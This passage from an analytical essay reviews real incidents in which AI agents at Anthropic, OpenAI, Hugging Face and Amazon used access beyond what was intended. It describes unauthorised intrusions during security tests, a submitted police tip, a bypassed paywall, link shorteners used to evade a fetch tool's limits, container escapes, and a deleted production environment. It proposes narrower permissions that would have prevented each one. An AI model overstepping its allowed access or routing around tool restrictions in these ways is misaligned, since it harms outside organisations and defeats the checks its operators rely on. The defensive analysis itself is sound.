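This weakens the argument from monitoring, since an alert has no effect if the person who receives it lets the run continue. OpenAI has changed that rule as well, and staff should now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

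### Test environments connected to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected, so Claude could reach those systems without escaping the environment.

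The network access was ambient because nobody had chosen to grant it. If the network had been off until someone passed the agents a connection, a forgotten setting would have left the tests isolated. A careless operator could still have exposed them, but only by actively passing the wrong connection. The tests were supposed to work offline, so the agents would have lost nothing they needed.

According to the instructions, any system the model found was part of the exercise. This was more harmful than merely failing to restrict the agent, because an agent that respected every boundary it knew about could still have attacked a real company. The instructions don't fully excuse the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm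 for the sake of a narrow task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different case on August 4. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. The model again ran without its usual cyber safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

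Access to the whole internet is a very broad grant. A list of permitted sites, or copies of sites hosted inside the test, would have narrowed it. Either might have spoiled the test if its purpose was to observe the model on the live internet. In that case, the testers accepted some overlap between $R$ and $H$ when they designed the test, and had to rely on supervision to handle that overlap.

Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In those run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. OpenAI's agents did break out of containers, so sandbox boundaries don't always hold. For less determined agents, the boundary's configuration may matter more than its strength.

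### Forms, fees and short links

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a set of milder incidents. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, and it sorts the behaviour into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
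- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool, which retrieves web pages.

The police tip form is the clearest example of authority that worked as designed. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it "may have information regarding this case" and leaving the name and contact fields empty. The form was open to the public, so there was no basis for the website to reject the tip. The mistake was letting an agent submit forms on real sites when it may only have needed to read the sites.

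Web access that can read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip. If the task was to practise filling in forms, a copy of the site would have worked just as well. But even a request to read a page sends information to the server. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example, typical of what it observed, in which an agent writes a question for other agents into the address of a page it requests. To prevent this, a harness has to limit which servers the agent can contact, as well as the type of request.

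The third category probably includes a case from Georgia. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested a token to query an online dashboard of vote counts, data that is normally sold. The totals were public, and Claude didn't access or change any voter registration records. The agent appears to have obtained the token just by asking for it. A rule against reading stored credentials would not have prevented this, because the credential didn't exist until the agent requested it. A harness could instead have limited the agent to a list of data sources and required a person to make any purchases or create any accounts.

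Anthropic doesn't specify the fetch tool's limits. If the tool checked addresses against a list, the shortened link would be another case of checking a name instead of the object it refers to, and the tool should follow the link and apply its rules to the final address. If the tool restricted something else, such as the form of an address, the fix would be different. In either case, the restriction applied to one tool's input, and the agent used an outside service to get an input that passed.

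Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the intrusions it reported earlier. It has still restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing, according to IANS.

### An engineer's permissions at Amazon

Ordinary development work can fail in the same way. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment. Employees said the company treated such tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. The engineers also hadn't needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

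Amazon denied that AI had caused the outage. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that any developer tool or manual command could have had the same result, and that the interruption affected only one service in one region. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and the company has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production.

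The two accounts disagree about blame but largely agree that the agent ran with an engineer's permissions and that those permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person could have deleted the environment with the same role. But a person might have hesitated before deleting a production environment to fix a smaller problem, and the role gave the agent the same permissions it would have given a person.

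Giving the agent a separate role without permission to delete production environments would have prevented the loss. The agent could probably still have made the repair, unless recreating the environment was the best solution. In that case, it could have prepared the change and left the deletion to someone with authority to approve it.

### Thirteen uses of authority

The table lists each distinct authority the agents used. Several come from the same incident because the agents at OpenAI combined access from many sources.

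| Incident | Authority used | Source | Design that would have removed it | Task still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the message board | Write access to the proxy | Granted | Access for downloads only | Yes |
| OpenAI: internet through the proxy | The proxy's connection | Flaw | A proxy that can contact only package registries | Yes |
| OpenAI: the renewed token | Administration of the proxy | Flaw | An interface without the renewal function | Yes |
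| OpenAI: exposed tokens | Other people's accounts | Ambient | No general internet access, or narrower tokens | Yes |
| OpenAI: the leftover key | The power to create administrator tokens | Ambient | Access only to the packages each agent needs | Yes |
| Hugging Face: the worker program | The worker's production credentials | Flaw | A worker without those credentials | Probably |
| Anthropic: four security tests | An internet connection | Ambient | No network until someone grants it | Yes |
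| UK AI Security Institute | An internet connection | Granted | A list of sites, or copies of them | Unclear |
| Anthropic: commands on a server | Control of another organisation's server | Flaw | A list of sites | Unclear |
| Anthropic: sensitive forms | Web access | Granted | Access for reading only, or a copy of the site | Unclear |
| Anthropic: data behind a token or fee | Web access | Granted | A list of data sources | Unclear |
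| Anthropic: shortened links | The fetch tool | Granted | A check on the final address | Unclear |
| Amazon | An engineer's role | Ambient | A narrower role for the agent | Probably |

Access was granted in five of the thirteen cases, ambient in four and gained through a flaw in four. For Hugging Face's worker, the last column refers to the worker's own job, which was to process datasets. The boundaries between categories are a matter of judgement. For example, if the Georgia dashboard was supposed to issue tokens only to paying customers, that case moves from "granted" to "flaw", and the counts become four, four and five.

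In nine of the thirteen cases, the agent used access that someone had given it or left open. A narrower grant could have removed that access, but better software wouldn't have. The software flaws still matter more than their number suggests, because the intrusion at Hugging Face depended on several of them. A capability design depends on the correct behavior of the programs an agent can call, and the package proxy was one of those programs.

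The last column is less encouraging, because all six of the clear "yes" answers come from tests that were supposed to run without the access the agent used. Withholding access that a task never needed is easy to justify. Where the agent had web access for a reason, the reports don't describe the task in enough detail to tell whether a narrower grant would have been enough. Coding agents on a developer's machine often need outside access too, to reach documentation, packages and a shared repository.

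### How far the count can be trusted

The count doesn't measure how often each kind of failure occurs, because companies investigate only some events and decide what to publish. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions. That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth intrusion from January 2026. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case of similar severity.

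That search is unusually thorough, but four in 481 million isn't a failure rate either, because the total includes many transcripts from agents that probably had no chance to reach an outside system. The search also looked for internet access, so it provides little evidence about agents that damaged files on their own machines. Successful containment is even harder to count, because cases where an agent tries a blocked route and gives up are rarely published.

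Most of the tests also differed from normal use in ways that made trouble more likely. Several asked the model to attack computer systems with cyber safeguards off, and some environments were misconfigured. A developer who asks an agent to fix `src/cart.py` isn't encouraging it to attack anything. But a developer's machine usually contains more useful credentials than a test container, and there may be nobody monitoring the network.

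The entries in the "design" column are inferences. Each names a change that would have removed the authority the agent used, but an agent that lost one route might have found another. OpenAI's repair in early July is the only case here in which someone made such a change and the same kind of agents then returned to the same kind of tasks. The blocked route stayed blocked, but within two days the agents found a different one through the same proxy. GitLab's suggestion to limit what the proxy itself can contact therefore looks stronger than blocking the functions that agents have already misused. If something outside the proxy enforces that limit, agents can't reach the destination by any route through the proxy, including routes nobody has found yet.
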